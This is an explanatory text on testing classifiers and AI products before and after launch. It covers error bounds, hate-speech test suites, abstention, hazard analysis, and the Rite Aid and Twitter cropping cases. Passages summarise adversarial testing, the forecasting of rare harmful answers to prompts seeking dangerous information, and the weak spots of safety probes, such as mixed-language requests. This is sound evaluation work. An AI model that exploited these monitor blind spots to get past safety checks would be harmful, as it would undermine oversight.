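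Giving a classifier fewer answers to choose from can raise its accuracy and still make the product worse. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) asked Jev which rule, if any, a Reddit comment had broken. Jev saw the community's rules and up to five similar past cases. In one version it could choose any rule, and in the other it could choose only rules broken in those past cases. Both versions included the option "No rules broken".

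| | All rules on the list | Only rules from similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.6% | 58.2% |
| Violations matched to the right rule | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Innocent comments cleared | 63.2% | 87.6% |

Half the comments in this test broke a rule. Suppose only 500 of every 10,000 do so in real use. With the full list, the classifier would find the right rule for about 220 of them and wrongly flag about 3,500 other comments. With the short list, it would find the right rule for about 140 and wrongly flag about 1,200. The short list would raise accuracy from 62% to 85%, but a community that mainly fears missing threats might still prefer the full list. If flagged comments were deleted automatically, neither version would be fit to use.

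Developers should test a classifier with the list of labels it will ship with. The test inputs should include people and things that no label was written for, and near misses that resemble a labeled category but don't belong to it. A developer who adds or removes a label, as Google did when it blocked "gorilla" in its Photos app, has made a new classifier and should test it again.

### What can a perfect test result prove?

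Even with the labels fixed, a developer can only test a small sample of what users will submit. Suppose a photo service tests 3,000 pictures and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of getting no errors in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

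n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tests with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.1%. If the real rate were any higher, all 3,000 tests would come out clean less than 5% of the time. The real rate may be far lower, but 3,000 tests aren't enough to establish that. A service that handles 10 million pictures a day could therefore be making up to 10,000 errors a day despite a perfect test result.

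The developer would need 30 million tests without an error to bring the bound down to one error a day. A person checking one picture every three seconds for eight hours a day would need about twelve years of working days to finish.

The bound is weaker for small groups. If 30 of the 3,000 pictures show people from a minority, the upper bound on the error rate for that group is almost 10%. The classifier could therefore make no errors on the test and still have an error rate for the minority high enough to cause a scandal.

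All this assumes that the test pictures are a random sample of what the product will receive. A developer can approximate this by sampling last month's traffic, but next month's will differ, and people may change what they submit because of how the product responds. The rule of three therefore gives the best case. Developers use most of the other methods to learn things that random sampling would take too long to reveal.

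### Testing for known weaknesses

A functional test checks one specific ability with cases written for the purpose. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built 29 such tests for hate speech classifiers. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. One interviewee complained that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse to condemn it, so the researchers wrote tests for that.

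Most of the 3,728 cases come from templates such as "I hate [group]", with seven groups filled in. Eleven of the tests contain harmless texts that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love [group]". These contrasts show whether a classifier reacts to a word and ignores the sentence around it. The table shows how often two commercial products were right in the winter of 2020–21.

| Test | Correct answer | Perspective | SiftNinja |
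|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Hateful | 100% | 4.5% |
| Hate that uses a slur | Hateful | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | Not hateful | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| "No [group] deserves to die" and similar | Not hateful | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Not hateful | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| All cases | | 76.6% | 33.2% |

Perspective, a Google product, recognised every direct threat but also flagged nearly every statement that a group did not deserve to die. SiftNinja did well on those statements mainly because it rarely flagged anything. Developers can act on both problems, but a single accuracy figure would have hidden them. The templates also reveal gaps between groups, since only the group's name changes. One research model correctly classified 35% of the template cases about women and about 70% of those about most other groups.

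Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. Röttger and colleagues stress that a good score shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. They left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, and they dropped cases on which fewer than four of five annotators agreed with the intended label. A perfect score therefore covers only clear cases in short English texts. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten other languages but had to omit reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. The rule of three doesn't apply to a clean HateCheck result, because hundreds of cases from the same templates are neither independent nor a sample of real posts.

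Current models come close to a perfect score. Paschalides and colleagues measured macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each class and then averages those scores. The best possible score is 1.

| Texts | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|
| HateCheck | 0.976 |
| Texts that people wrote to fool classifiers | 0.897 |
| Posts from Twitter and Gab | 0.776 |
| Comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter | 0.682 |

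On the Twitter and Gab posts, 36% of the texts that the model flagged as hateful were not hateful according to the human labels, and users would see these as wrongful flags. A developer who had only the first row would think the problem was nearly solved. Part of the drop on real posts probably reflects unclear cases and disagreement among labellers, and for one dataset the researchers had to borrow a definition from another paper. GPT-6 Sol may also have seen HateCheck during training, because it has been public for years.

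The error rates of commercial moderation services vary widely with the kind of text. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five services. Amazon's service missed 8% of toxic texts in a set of long online comments and 52% in a set of mostly machine-written texts that express hate without slurs. It wrongly flagged 7.5% of harmless texts among the long comments and 44% among short social media posts. Google's service did worst on a set of 400 sentences about Jewish people, flagging 385 of them although half were harmless. Several of the services date from 2023 or earlier, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The variation still matters to customers, because no single error rate described any of these services.

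### Asking people to break it

Functional tests check for weaknesses that somebody has already thought of. In adversarial testing, people try to make the classifier fail in any way they can. The texts in the second row of the table above came from four rounds of adversarial testing. Annotators wrote texts to fool a hate speech classifier and made small edits to existing texts, such as swapping the name of a group or adding a "not", that changed the correct label.

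Letting testers choose their own inputs finds failures that no prepared list contains, especially if the testers differ in background and language. If testers had tried Google Photos on many pictures of Black people, they might have discovered that it labeled some of them "gorillas" before a user did.

Adversarial testing doesn't measure a classifier's error rate in deployment. If 20 testers make 500 attempts in total and succeed 15 times, the 3% success rate reflects who the testers were and how hard they tried. Ordinary users might trigger the same failures once in a million inputs, while a determined attacker might trigger them every time. Finding no failures is also hard to interpret, because the testers may have lacked imagination or run out of time.

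Developers can train on the failures that testers find, but the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. Paschalides and colleagues trained a small classifier on the adversarial texts, and it scored 0.845 on HateCheck. This was the only time one of their classifiers did well on a dataset other than its own, and both the adversarial dataset and HateCheck consist of texts written to probe classifiers rather than ordinary posts.

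### Detecting the unfamiliar

Nobody can test every input in advance, but a product can try to recognise unusual inputs as they arrive. One common method flags inputs that the classifier labels with low confidence. Another measures how far an input's embedding lies from those of the training data. This could allow a classifier trained on whole faces to refuse a picture that shows only a pair of eyes.

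The base rate is a problem here as well. Suppose 1% of 10 million daily inputs are of a kind that was not in the model's training data, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 90,000 unfamiliar inputs and 495,000 familiar ones, so about 85% of the flags are false. It misses the other 10,000 unfamiliar inputs.

Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable sign of error, because a model may classify a strange picture correctly and an ordinary one incorrectly. Low confidence is unreliable too, since a classifier can be confident and wrong, as Sahoo and colleagues found with toxicity classifiers.

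### When declining to answer widens the gap

A classifier with a warning signal can abstain, as the eye-screening system in Thailand did when it rejected dim photographs. It then answers only when it is confident, and people handle the rest. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that abstaining can improve average accuracy while making results worse for the people the classifier already serves badly.

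An invented example shows how. A classifier handles 900 inputs from a large group and 100 from a small one.

| | Large group | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 700 | 20 | 720 |
| Right but unsure | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| Wrong but unsure | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Wrong and confident | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Accuracy if it always answers | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| Accuracy if it answers only when confident | 97% | 44% | 94% |

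Abstention removes the two middle rows. In the large group those rows contain most of the mistakes, while in the small group they contain mostly correct answers. The company would report accuracy rising from 87% to 94%, but more than half of the answers it gives to the small group would be wrong.

Confident mistakes of this kind arise when a model relies on a shortcut. One of the researchers' five datasets consists of chest X-rays, in which the model has to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who most need a diagnosis because they may still be untreated. Their X-rays look ordinary, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs probably wouldn't flag them either.

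Jones and colleagues defined an answer's margin as the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the answers with margins near zero. Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the average margin is 0.5, the model is right 69% of the time, and removing every margin between −1 and 1 raises its accuracy on the remaining answers to 82%. If the average is −0.5, the same rule lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%. Real margins are less regular, but the researchers prove a similar pattern for a broad family of symmetric curves.

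Abstention improved average accuracy on all five datasets. Accuracy for the worst-performing group fell steadily in a test of hair colour in celebrity photographs, and went up and down in three others, including the X-rays. In the fifth, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose for every group, but the gap between groups grew. When the model answered only half the questions, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

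As a remedy, the researchers trained models to reach similar accuracy in every group before allowing any abstention, and abstention then helped every group. This method requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, and many developers don't have that information or may not collect it.

Letting a classifier abstain when it is unsure can still be very useful. Mazzoni and Failla had Jev judge posts from the social network Bluesky as safe or unsafe. If Jev decided only when its confidence was at least 0.8, it would handle 72% of the posts with 94% accuracy, compared with 87% when it judges every post. Laya, a rival model, would handle 19% of the posts and be slightly less accurate than if it judged them all. These figures are averages over all posts, so a platform would still need to check whose posts the model confidently misjudges and whose wait longest for a human reviewer.

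### Forecasting failures that no test has found

Some failures are so rare that a test of ordinary size will miss them, yet they become likely once millions of people use the product. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict them. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that gets a safe answer in a test may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one. A developer can estimate that chance for each prompt, for example by sampling many answers, even if the ordinary test found no failure.

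The most dangerous prompt in a set usually gets worse as the set grows, and the researchers found that it does so in a regular way. If p is the chance that the worst prompt produces a bad answer, the logarithm of p shrinks towards zero by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this made-up example, the factor is 0.75.

| Number of prompts | Chance of a bad answer from the worst one | |
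|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ = 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³ = 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·²⁵ = 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁶⁹ = 2.1% | Forecast |

The method fits the trend to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test and extends it. It can also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer across the whole set of prompts. If there are 100,000 prompts and each has a one in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

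The team tested the method on prompts that tried to extract dangerous information from several Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical method did so 72% of the time. An underestimate is the worse mistake because it could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

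A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a clean test alone gives no estimate of how bad the worst prompt could be. The larger weakness is that the method assumes future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts, which won't hold when attackers study a model and adapt. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, so forecasting from 3,000 pictures to 10 million would go beyond what they tried. A photo classifier that always gives the same picture the same label also has no hidden chance of failure on each picture to measure. Its developer would have to extrapolate from something else, such as how close each score came to the threshold, and this study doesn't show whether that would work.

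### A harmful request and a safe answer

A good result on a test of whether a safety classifier recognises dangerous requests doesn't show that the product is safe, though some developers treat it as evidence, because recognising a harmful request is different from predicting an unsafe answer. In *Latent Safety Probes*, published in November 2026, Li, Yang and colleagues studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal state while it processes a request. In one example, a user asked for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model refused. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests correctly gave this one a score of 0.998, and a second probe, trained to predict unsafe answers, correctly gave it 0.069, since the refusal was safe.

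In the researchers' main comparison, probes detected harmful requests with an AUC of 0.98 but unsafe answers with an AUC of only 0.83. Some requests appeared in both the training and test data, so these figures may be too high. On requests that mixed languages, the probes did little better than chance, and training them on ten languages didn't help.

A filter can detect harmful requests perfectly in a company's tests and still be poor at detecting unsafe answers. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 harmful requests, refuses 950 of them, and gives unsafe answers to the other 50. A filter that judges only requests and flags all 1,000 has made no mistakes on requests, but its precision as a detector of unsafe answers is 5%. It would also miss every harmful answer to a harmless request, such as a wrong dose given to a worried parent.

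The results were better when the researchers trained new probes on whether the answer was unsafe and tested them on requests not in the training data. The AUC was 0.98 for Llama and between 0.89 and 0.94 for three other models. The Llama probe also predicted which harmful requests would get an unsafe answer, with an AUC of 0.97. A probe can therefore predict behaviour if developers train and test it on behaviour. However, other language models labelled the answers, so any mistakes those models share would affect both the probe's training and its test. Checking a sample of the answers by hand would show how serious that problem is.

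## How can a whole product feature be assessed before launch?

Hazard analysis covers the whole product. The people building the product list the harms they want to prevent, then work backwards to the situations and decisions that could cause them. Even if a chatbot's filter predicts unsafe answers perfectly, harm can still come from the rule that suspends an account or from an employee who misreads an appeal.

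### When every part works and someone still gets hurt

In failure mode and effects analysis, a long-established method, a team starts by listing each part of the product, the ways it can fail and what would happen next. In a common version, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for frequency and for how hard it is to notice, then multiplies the three scores. Suppose a photo app's team scores labelling a person "gorilla" at 10 × 1 × 4 = 40 and failing to label a sofa at 2 × 8 × 3 = 48. By this ranking the team would fix the sofa error first, so it should review the most severe failures separately, whatever their total.

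The method is good at finding a camera that blurs or a server that crashes, but weaker when the parts work and the problem is how they interact. At Kenwood High School, for example, the reviewers correctly cancelled the gun alert, but armed police still handcuffed a student because the principal didn't know about the cancellation. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) similarly attributes the explosion of the Ariane 501 rocket and the crash of the Mars Polar Lander to failures of control rather than to a series of broken parts.

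The team, from the Naval Postgraduate School in California, recommends system-theoretic process analysis, a method associated with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazardous states, which are conditions of the system that could lead to a loss.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what can act on each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
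3. Take each action in the drawing and ask when it would be unsafe. Harm could come from not doing it, from doing it, from doing it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or from doing it too much or too little.
4. Work out what could lead to each unsafe action, and write a requirement that would prevent it.

The requirement doesn't dictate a solution. A team might meet it by redesigning the product, monitoring it or training the people who use it.

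Jatho and colleagues tried the method on two systems, one of which gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for a patient's risk of misusing prescription drugs. At least 27 states use such scores, by the team's informal count. The states want to prevent addiction and overdose deaths, but the scores are designed to reduce drug diversion, which is the illegal distribution or abuse of prescription drugs. Jatho and colleagues concluded that reducing diversion could instead lead to more deaths. This could happen if patients who lose a prescription buy something more dangerous on the street. An accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem, because a score could predict diversion perfectly and still lead doctors to harm patients.

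### An album that suggests labels

Suppose the makers of a photo app plan to add a feature that suggests a label for every picture. Friends and relatives also see the labels in albums shared with them. When the phone is full, the app offers to delete every picture labelled "screenshot".

The team starts by listing the possible losses. A label could demean someone in a picture, reveal something private or upset a grieving owner. The owner could also lose pictures she wanted to keep. For each loss, the team looks for a hazardous state it can control. For example, it can control whether an animal label appears on a picture of a person, though not how an insulted person feels.

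The next step is to draw how the feature works. The model scores the labels, a filter removes some of them, and the app shows the best one left. The owner accepts, changes or ignores it, and her taps go back to the developers as feedback. The drawing would reveal two gaps. Friends who see an insulting label have no way to report it, and the app treats ignored suggestions as accepted.

The team can then examine one action, showing a label to everyone in a shared album:

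- If the app doesn't show it, a blind relative who relies on labels won't know what is in the picture.
- If the app shows it, people may read something insulting or private.
- If the app shows it too early, they read it before the owner has a chance to remove it.
- If the app shows it for too long, it stays on their phones after she deletes it.

A test of the model would help only with the insults. The finished hazard table might look like this.

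| Hazardous state | How it could arise | Control | Launch criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picture of a person has an animal label | The model misreads the picture | The app suggests no animal labels when it detects a person | None in 30,000 pictures of people, with at least 3,000 for each range of skin tones |
| A shared album reveals a pregnancy | The label is correct, but the owner has told nobody | The label set contains nothing about health | Two reviewers find no such label in the set |
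| A picture of a funeral has the label "party" | Both have flowers, crowds and formal clothes | The app uses "gathering" for both | No cheerful label on 300 pictures of funerals |
| The app offers to delete a picture the owner wants | A photographed letter looks like a screenshot | The app keeps deleted pictures for 30 days | At least 19 of 20 testers can restore a picture without help |

By the rule of three, an app that labels 10 million pictures of people a day could still put animal labels on 1,000 of them, even after 30,000 clean results. So the team might also show a label to other people only after the owner has accepted it. If owners accept one wrong label in 50 by mistake, about 20 a day would reach other people.

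Asking the owner to approve a label first doesn't protect the owner. Jacky Alciné was both the user and one of the people in the pictures when Google Photos labelled them "Gorillas", so he would have been the first to see the suggestion. To protect him, the app has to block animal labels on photos of people before anyone sees them, which means that a photo of a girl on a pony gets no "horse" label. The block also depends on a second classifier that detects people. That classifier may fail on the same dark-skinned faces that the labelling model mislabels, so the team has to test the two together.

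The team should also set the launch criteria before it sees any results. Otherwise, if it finds three animal labels a week before launch, it will be tempted to decide that three was always acceptable. Some of the team's assumptions, such as the one in 50, are guesses that it can check by first releasing the feature to a small share of users.

### Saying where a product works

Makers of self-driving cars state an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which they claim the car can drive itself. A car that works on dry motorways in daylight may be unsafe in snow, and the maker has to plan what the car will do when snow starts to fall.

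A developer can write the same kind of statement for a classifier. For an eye-screening model, the statement could list the cameras, room brightness and patient ages for which tests support using the model, and what the nurse should do with all other patients. A visit to the Thai clinics before launch might have shown Google that many of their rooms were too bright for its model.

The makers of a photo app can't tell people what to photograph, so their conditions of use mostly concern the labels. The licence could state that the labels are meant to help owners find their own pictures, and that nobody may use them to make decisions about a person. A letting agency that fines tenants over a "dog" label would break that second condition.

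Such a statement protects people only if somebody enforces it. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had detailed written rules about picture quality for its face recognition system, but according to the US government, Rite Aid employees regularly ignored them.

### The checks that Rite Aid missed

Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct, according to a press release from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. The FTC took the company to court in December 2023. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so the details below are the government's account.

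The cameras compared customers with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people. A match above the threshold triggered an alert on employees' phones with an instruction. For most people on the list, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The alerts generally didn't include the match's score, so employees couldn't tell a strong match from a weak one.

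According to the FTC's complaint (2023), employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another case, the software matched a Black woman with a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before they noticed the mistake.

The table lists the alleged failures beside the remedies in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which a federal judge signed on 23 February 2024.

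| Check | What the FTC alleges | What the order requires |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the losses | An internal presentation on expanding the programme listed one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance" | A written assessment of possible injury, stigma and distress, before use and every year |
| Testing | Rite Aid tested neither supplier's software before using it | Tests before launch and every year, in conditions like those of real use, with differences between groups |
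| Controlling the inputs | Many watchlist pictures were blurred or badly lit | Written quality standards and a monthly clear-out of bad pictures |
| Training | Employees never learned how to compare faces | Yearly training, which must also cover people's tendency to trust machines |
| Feedback | Employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts over several months | A record of whether each alert was wrong and what employees did about it |
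| Stopping | Rite Aid went on telling employees to act on alerts without good reason to trust them | No use without sound scientific evidence that the output is likely to be accurate |

The order also bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. The remaining requirements apply to any other biometric surveillance it uses there, and to face recognition once the ban ends.

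Poor feedback let one bad picture keep triggering alerts. Employees in the Bronx added the picture to the watchlist in May 2020, and by July it had caused more than 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of the total for that period. Over 99% came from stores in or near Los Angeles, on the other side of the country. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of the alerts, and it was always "Bad Match". Under the order, the company must review pictures monthly and remove any linked to two or more wrong matches. If someone had checked the records, this rule would have led to the Bronx picture being removed early.

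Other harm came from where Rite Aid installed the system, which no test of the software would have covered. About 80% of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas. Stores in those other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have face recognition, which raised their customers' exposure to false matches. For this reason, the order requires the company to assess where it installs a system as well as how well the system works.

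Employees also went beyond the instructions in the alerts. When the instruction was to observe a customer or offer help, they more often recorded asking the person to leave. A team that estimated the harm of a false alarm from the written instructions would have set the threshold too low.

Rite Aid kept so few records that it couldn't have shown how many of the alerts were right, or whether the cameras prevented any thefts. It could still have argued that shoplifting is a real problem and that some of the alerts were right.

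### Rules that depend on the purpose

The Rite Aid order binds one company, but the European Union's AI Act will require similar checks from many, depending on what their systems are for. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as quoted in Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, an online copy of the law. The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents count as evidence of that purpose. A model that sorts holiday pictures may carry no special duties, while a similar model that helps an employer sort job applicants can count as high-risk.

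High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Providers of systems for these uses have duties under three articles that directly concern deployment context.

Article 9 requires providers to do something close to a hazard analysis. They must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended, and estimate the risks under foreseeable misuse. They must also take measures against the risks they find and use data collected after launch to look for others (European Commission's *Article 9*).

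Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data must take into account the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of the intended use, as far as the purpose requires. A provider that trained a hospital model in one country would have to consider whether its data suited the patients and practices of another.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare that level in the instructions (European Commission's *Article 15*). A buyer still needs to ask about the other parts of the expected-harm formula.

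None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as those used in hiring, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028 (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives as one reason for the delay that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late.

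The amendment also makes it easier to check whether error rates differ between groups. A company can't compare error rates by ethnicity unless it is allowed to use data on people's ethnicity. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. The amended law extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI.

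Sorting systems by purpose directs most of the assessment work to those whose mistakes could lead to someone losing a job or their freedom. But a product can do harm without being on the high-risk list. Neither Google Photos' animal labels nor Twitter's image-cropping tool would probably count as high-risk.

### Whom did Twitter crop out?

Twitter began cropping pictures automatically in 2018, so that previews would have a consistent size and users could see more posts at once. The tool used a model trained on records of eye movements. The model divided a picture into a grid and gave each point a saliency score, a prediction of how likely people are to look there. It was not strictly a classifier, because it didn't put pictures or people into categories. The tool cropped the picture around the point with the highest score, or around the centre if the left and right sides scored almost the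 same. If two people stood far apart, the preview might show only one of them.

Twitter had checked for bias before launch. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) explains that its staff combined two faces into one picture and recorded which face had the highest score. They did this 200 times for each of four comparisons, three by race and one by sex, and found no bias.

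In September 2020, users posted examples in which the preview showed a lighter-skinned person and cut out a darker-skinned one. Others complained that it focused on women's bodies instead of their faces. A third concern was that people posting pictures had no say in the crop.

*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) reports a larger test by Twitter's own researchers. They used pictures of celebrities labelled by race and sex, drew one at random from each of two groups, joined them side by side and recorded where the highest score fell. They repeated this 10,000 times for every pair of groups. The table combines their results with those in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021).

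| Comparison | Group chosen more often | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

With 200 trials, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. If the true preference for white people was 54%, a test that small would fail to detect it about four times in five. Even 10,000 trials leave some doubt, because they reused the same pictures and the smallest of the four groups had only 213. The reported margin of one point accounts for the random pairing of pictures, but not for uncertainty about how the model would treat pictures of other people.

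Whether the model passes also depends on how much difference an evaluator will accept. Yee and colleagues divide the rate for the less favoured group by the rate for the more favoured group, and count a ratio of 1 − ε or less as disparate impact, where ε is the shortfall allowed. The ratio is 46/54, or 0.85, for race and 42/58, or 0.72, for sex. The model therefore passes on race but fails on sex when ε is 0.2, and fails on both when ε is 0.1.

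The background of the pictures may explain part of the gap. When the researchers scored each picture separately before comparing them, the tool's preference for white men over Black men reversed, and its preference for white women over Black women shrank. Most of the pictures had dark backgrounds, which make light skin stand out. One Twitter user tried 92 pairs of faces on a white background, and the tool favoured the Black faces. Yee and colleagues call the explanation speculative and say it wouldn't excuse the result.

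They found less support for the complaint that the tool cropped pictures to focus on women's bodies. For each sex, it cropped at most three of 100 pictures away from the head, typically to show something like the number on a sports shirt.

Choosing only the highest-scoring point also turns small differences into large ones. Suppose two people in a picture score 0.51 and 0.50. The preview shows the first person every time anybody shares the picture, so after a million views of the preview, nobody has seen the second person in it. The researchers call this argmax bias, after the mathematical term for the option with the highest value.

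### Why Twitter didn't just close the gap

Yee and colleagues argued that retraining Twitter's cropping model to choose each group half the time would not have been enough, because equal rates don't account for what a picture means. Cutting a Black woman out of a picture of software engineers is different from cutting her out of a picture of criminals, and a model could do equal amounts of both. Viewers also don't know why a preview shows a woman's chest, so even if the model selected the number on her shirt, the crop can look like another picture that objectifies women.

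The researchers also objected to the task itself. A fairness test of the crops assumes that every picture has a best crop and that software should choose it. They thought the person posting the picture should choose, and they compared several ways to return that choice to users.

| Option | Who decides | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Crop around the highest score | The software | Tiny differences decide who appears |
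| Choose a point at random, weighted by score | The software | The same picture gets different crops |
| Offer several high-scoring points | The user, from a short list | The right point may not be on it |
| Let the user mark a point | The user | It is a nuisance for people who don't care |
| Show the whole picture | Nobody needs to | Very long or wide pictures become tiny |

Twitter chose to show the whole picture in most cases. It promised in October 2020 to rely less on the model, began testing a new display in March 2021 and released it to everyone by May. The new display showed pictures of standard shapes in full and gave users a true preview before they posted. The company concluded that cropping is "a decision best made by people".

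Dropping automatic cropping was a good decision partly because the feature was only a convenience, and the worst result of losing it was a less tidy page. A hospital with a poor sepsis alert can't hand the decision to patients in the same way, because they can't diagnose sepsis themselves. User control also doesn't stop someone from deliberately cropping a colleague out of a picture, though the colleague can then complain to the person who did it. Twitter said that people liked the new display but gave no figures, so it is hard to say how much harm the change prevented.

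### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Twitter wrote in 2020 that it should have done better at anticipating the harm. A team could have found the problem without collecting any pictures by asking what happens when a preview leaves somebody out, though that is easier to see in hindsight. A common objection to hazard analysis is that people can list only the harms they can imagine, and engineers with similar lives may all fail to imagine the same ones.

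Jatho and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the results depend on which experts take part, more than in a conventional safety analysis. Five machine learning researchers, a sociologist and a specialist in the method analysed the drug scores. The team for their other case, a face recognition system, had no sociologist, but they say the sociologist's earlier work helped there too. They had no direct access to either system, so they worked from public manuals, patents and similar documents. Outsiders can evidently do a useful analysis this way, though they may get details of the product wrong.

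The method helps a team imagine possible failures more systematically. Because it requires an answer about timing for every action, someone may think of a label appearing too early when they otherwise never would. The team can also read about past incidents, ask people who might be hurt by the product, and hire testers to attack the product. For example, news reports of a 2015 incident gave photo companies reason to check for animal labels on Black people.

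A company can also estimate how many hazards its teams have missed, using a method similar to one ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose two teams analyse the same feature independently. One finds 20 hazards and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team therefore found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, its 15 imply a total of about 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing. This estimate is probably too low, because two teams from the same company are likely to miss the same hazards, but a small overlap would still be a clear sign that the company should keep looking.

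It is harder to say how well hazard analysis predicts harm. Jatho and colleagues cite an encouraging record of success in fields from nuclear power to space flight. But engineers there mostly worry about explosions and crashes, and foreseeing that a customer will feel humiliated may take different skills. The drug-score study shows that the method can find a social harm that accuracy tests would miss, but two case studies can't show what share of such harms it would find.

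The Rite Aid and Twitter cases don't settle the question either, because anyone analysing them today already knows what went wrong. In a fairer test, teams would deposit their hazard lists before launch, and somebody else would compare the lists with the complaints and injuries that followed. The comparison should count only hazards that a team took seriously enough to control, since a list of 400 possible harms will include almost any harm that occurs.

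## How is harm measured once a product is live?

Before launch, a developer can test a product on inputs whose correct answers are already known. Once the product is live, someone has to work out the correct answers, and people usually check only the inputs that the classifier flagged.

### Errors that nobody checks

Suppose a platform's classifier removes 10,000 posts in a month. Reviewers check them all and find that 8,000 broke the rules. Users also report 20 rule-breaking posts that the classifier left up. The classifier caught 8,000 of the 8,020 known violations, so its recall seems to be 99.8%. Its true recall may be lower, because nobody has checked the posts that the classifier left up and no user reported. This problem is called verification bias. People check flagged cases more often than unflagged ones, so the checked cases don't represent the rest.

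Acting on a flag can hide the classifier's errors. When a bank refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so it can count the bad loans it approved but not the good ones it refused. Other errors are discovered only later. A borrower may default three years after approval, by which time the bank may have replaced the model.

Many people who are harmed never complain. They may not know that a classifier was involved, like the suspects in unlogged British face searches, or they may think a complaint isn't worth the trouble.

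### Auditing what the classifier left alone

To find the missing errors, the platform can check a random sample of unflagged posts. Suppose it handled 1,000,000 posts that month and left 990,000 up. Reviewers check 2,000 of those at random and find four violations. If the other posts are similar, the classifier missed:

990,000 × 4/2,000 = 1,980

Recall is then about 80%, not 99.8%. But four is a small number, and another sample might have contained two violations or eight. The usual 95% interval for a count of four runs from 1.09 to 10.24. Scaling up both ends gives about 540 to 5,070 misses, so recall could be from 61% to 94%.

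A larger sample narrows the range slowly. If reviewers checked 8,000 posts and found 16 violations, the interval would still run from about 1,130 to 3,220. They could instead concentrate on posts that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. Suppose there are 20,000 such posts, and a sample of 1,000 contains 70 violations, which implies 1,400 misses. If a second sample of 1,000 from the 970,000 lower-scoring posts contains no violations, those posts could still include up to about 2,900 by the rule of three.

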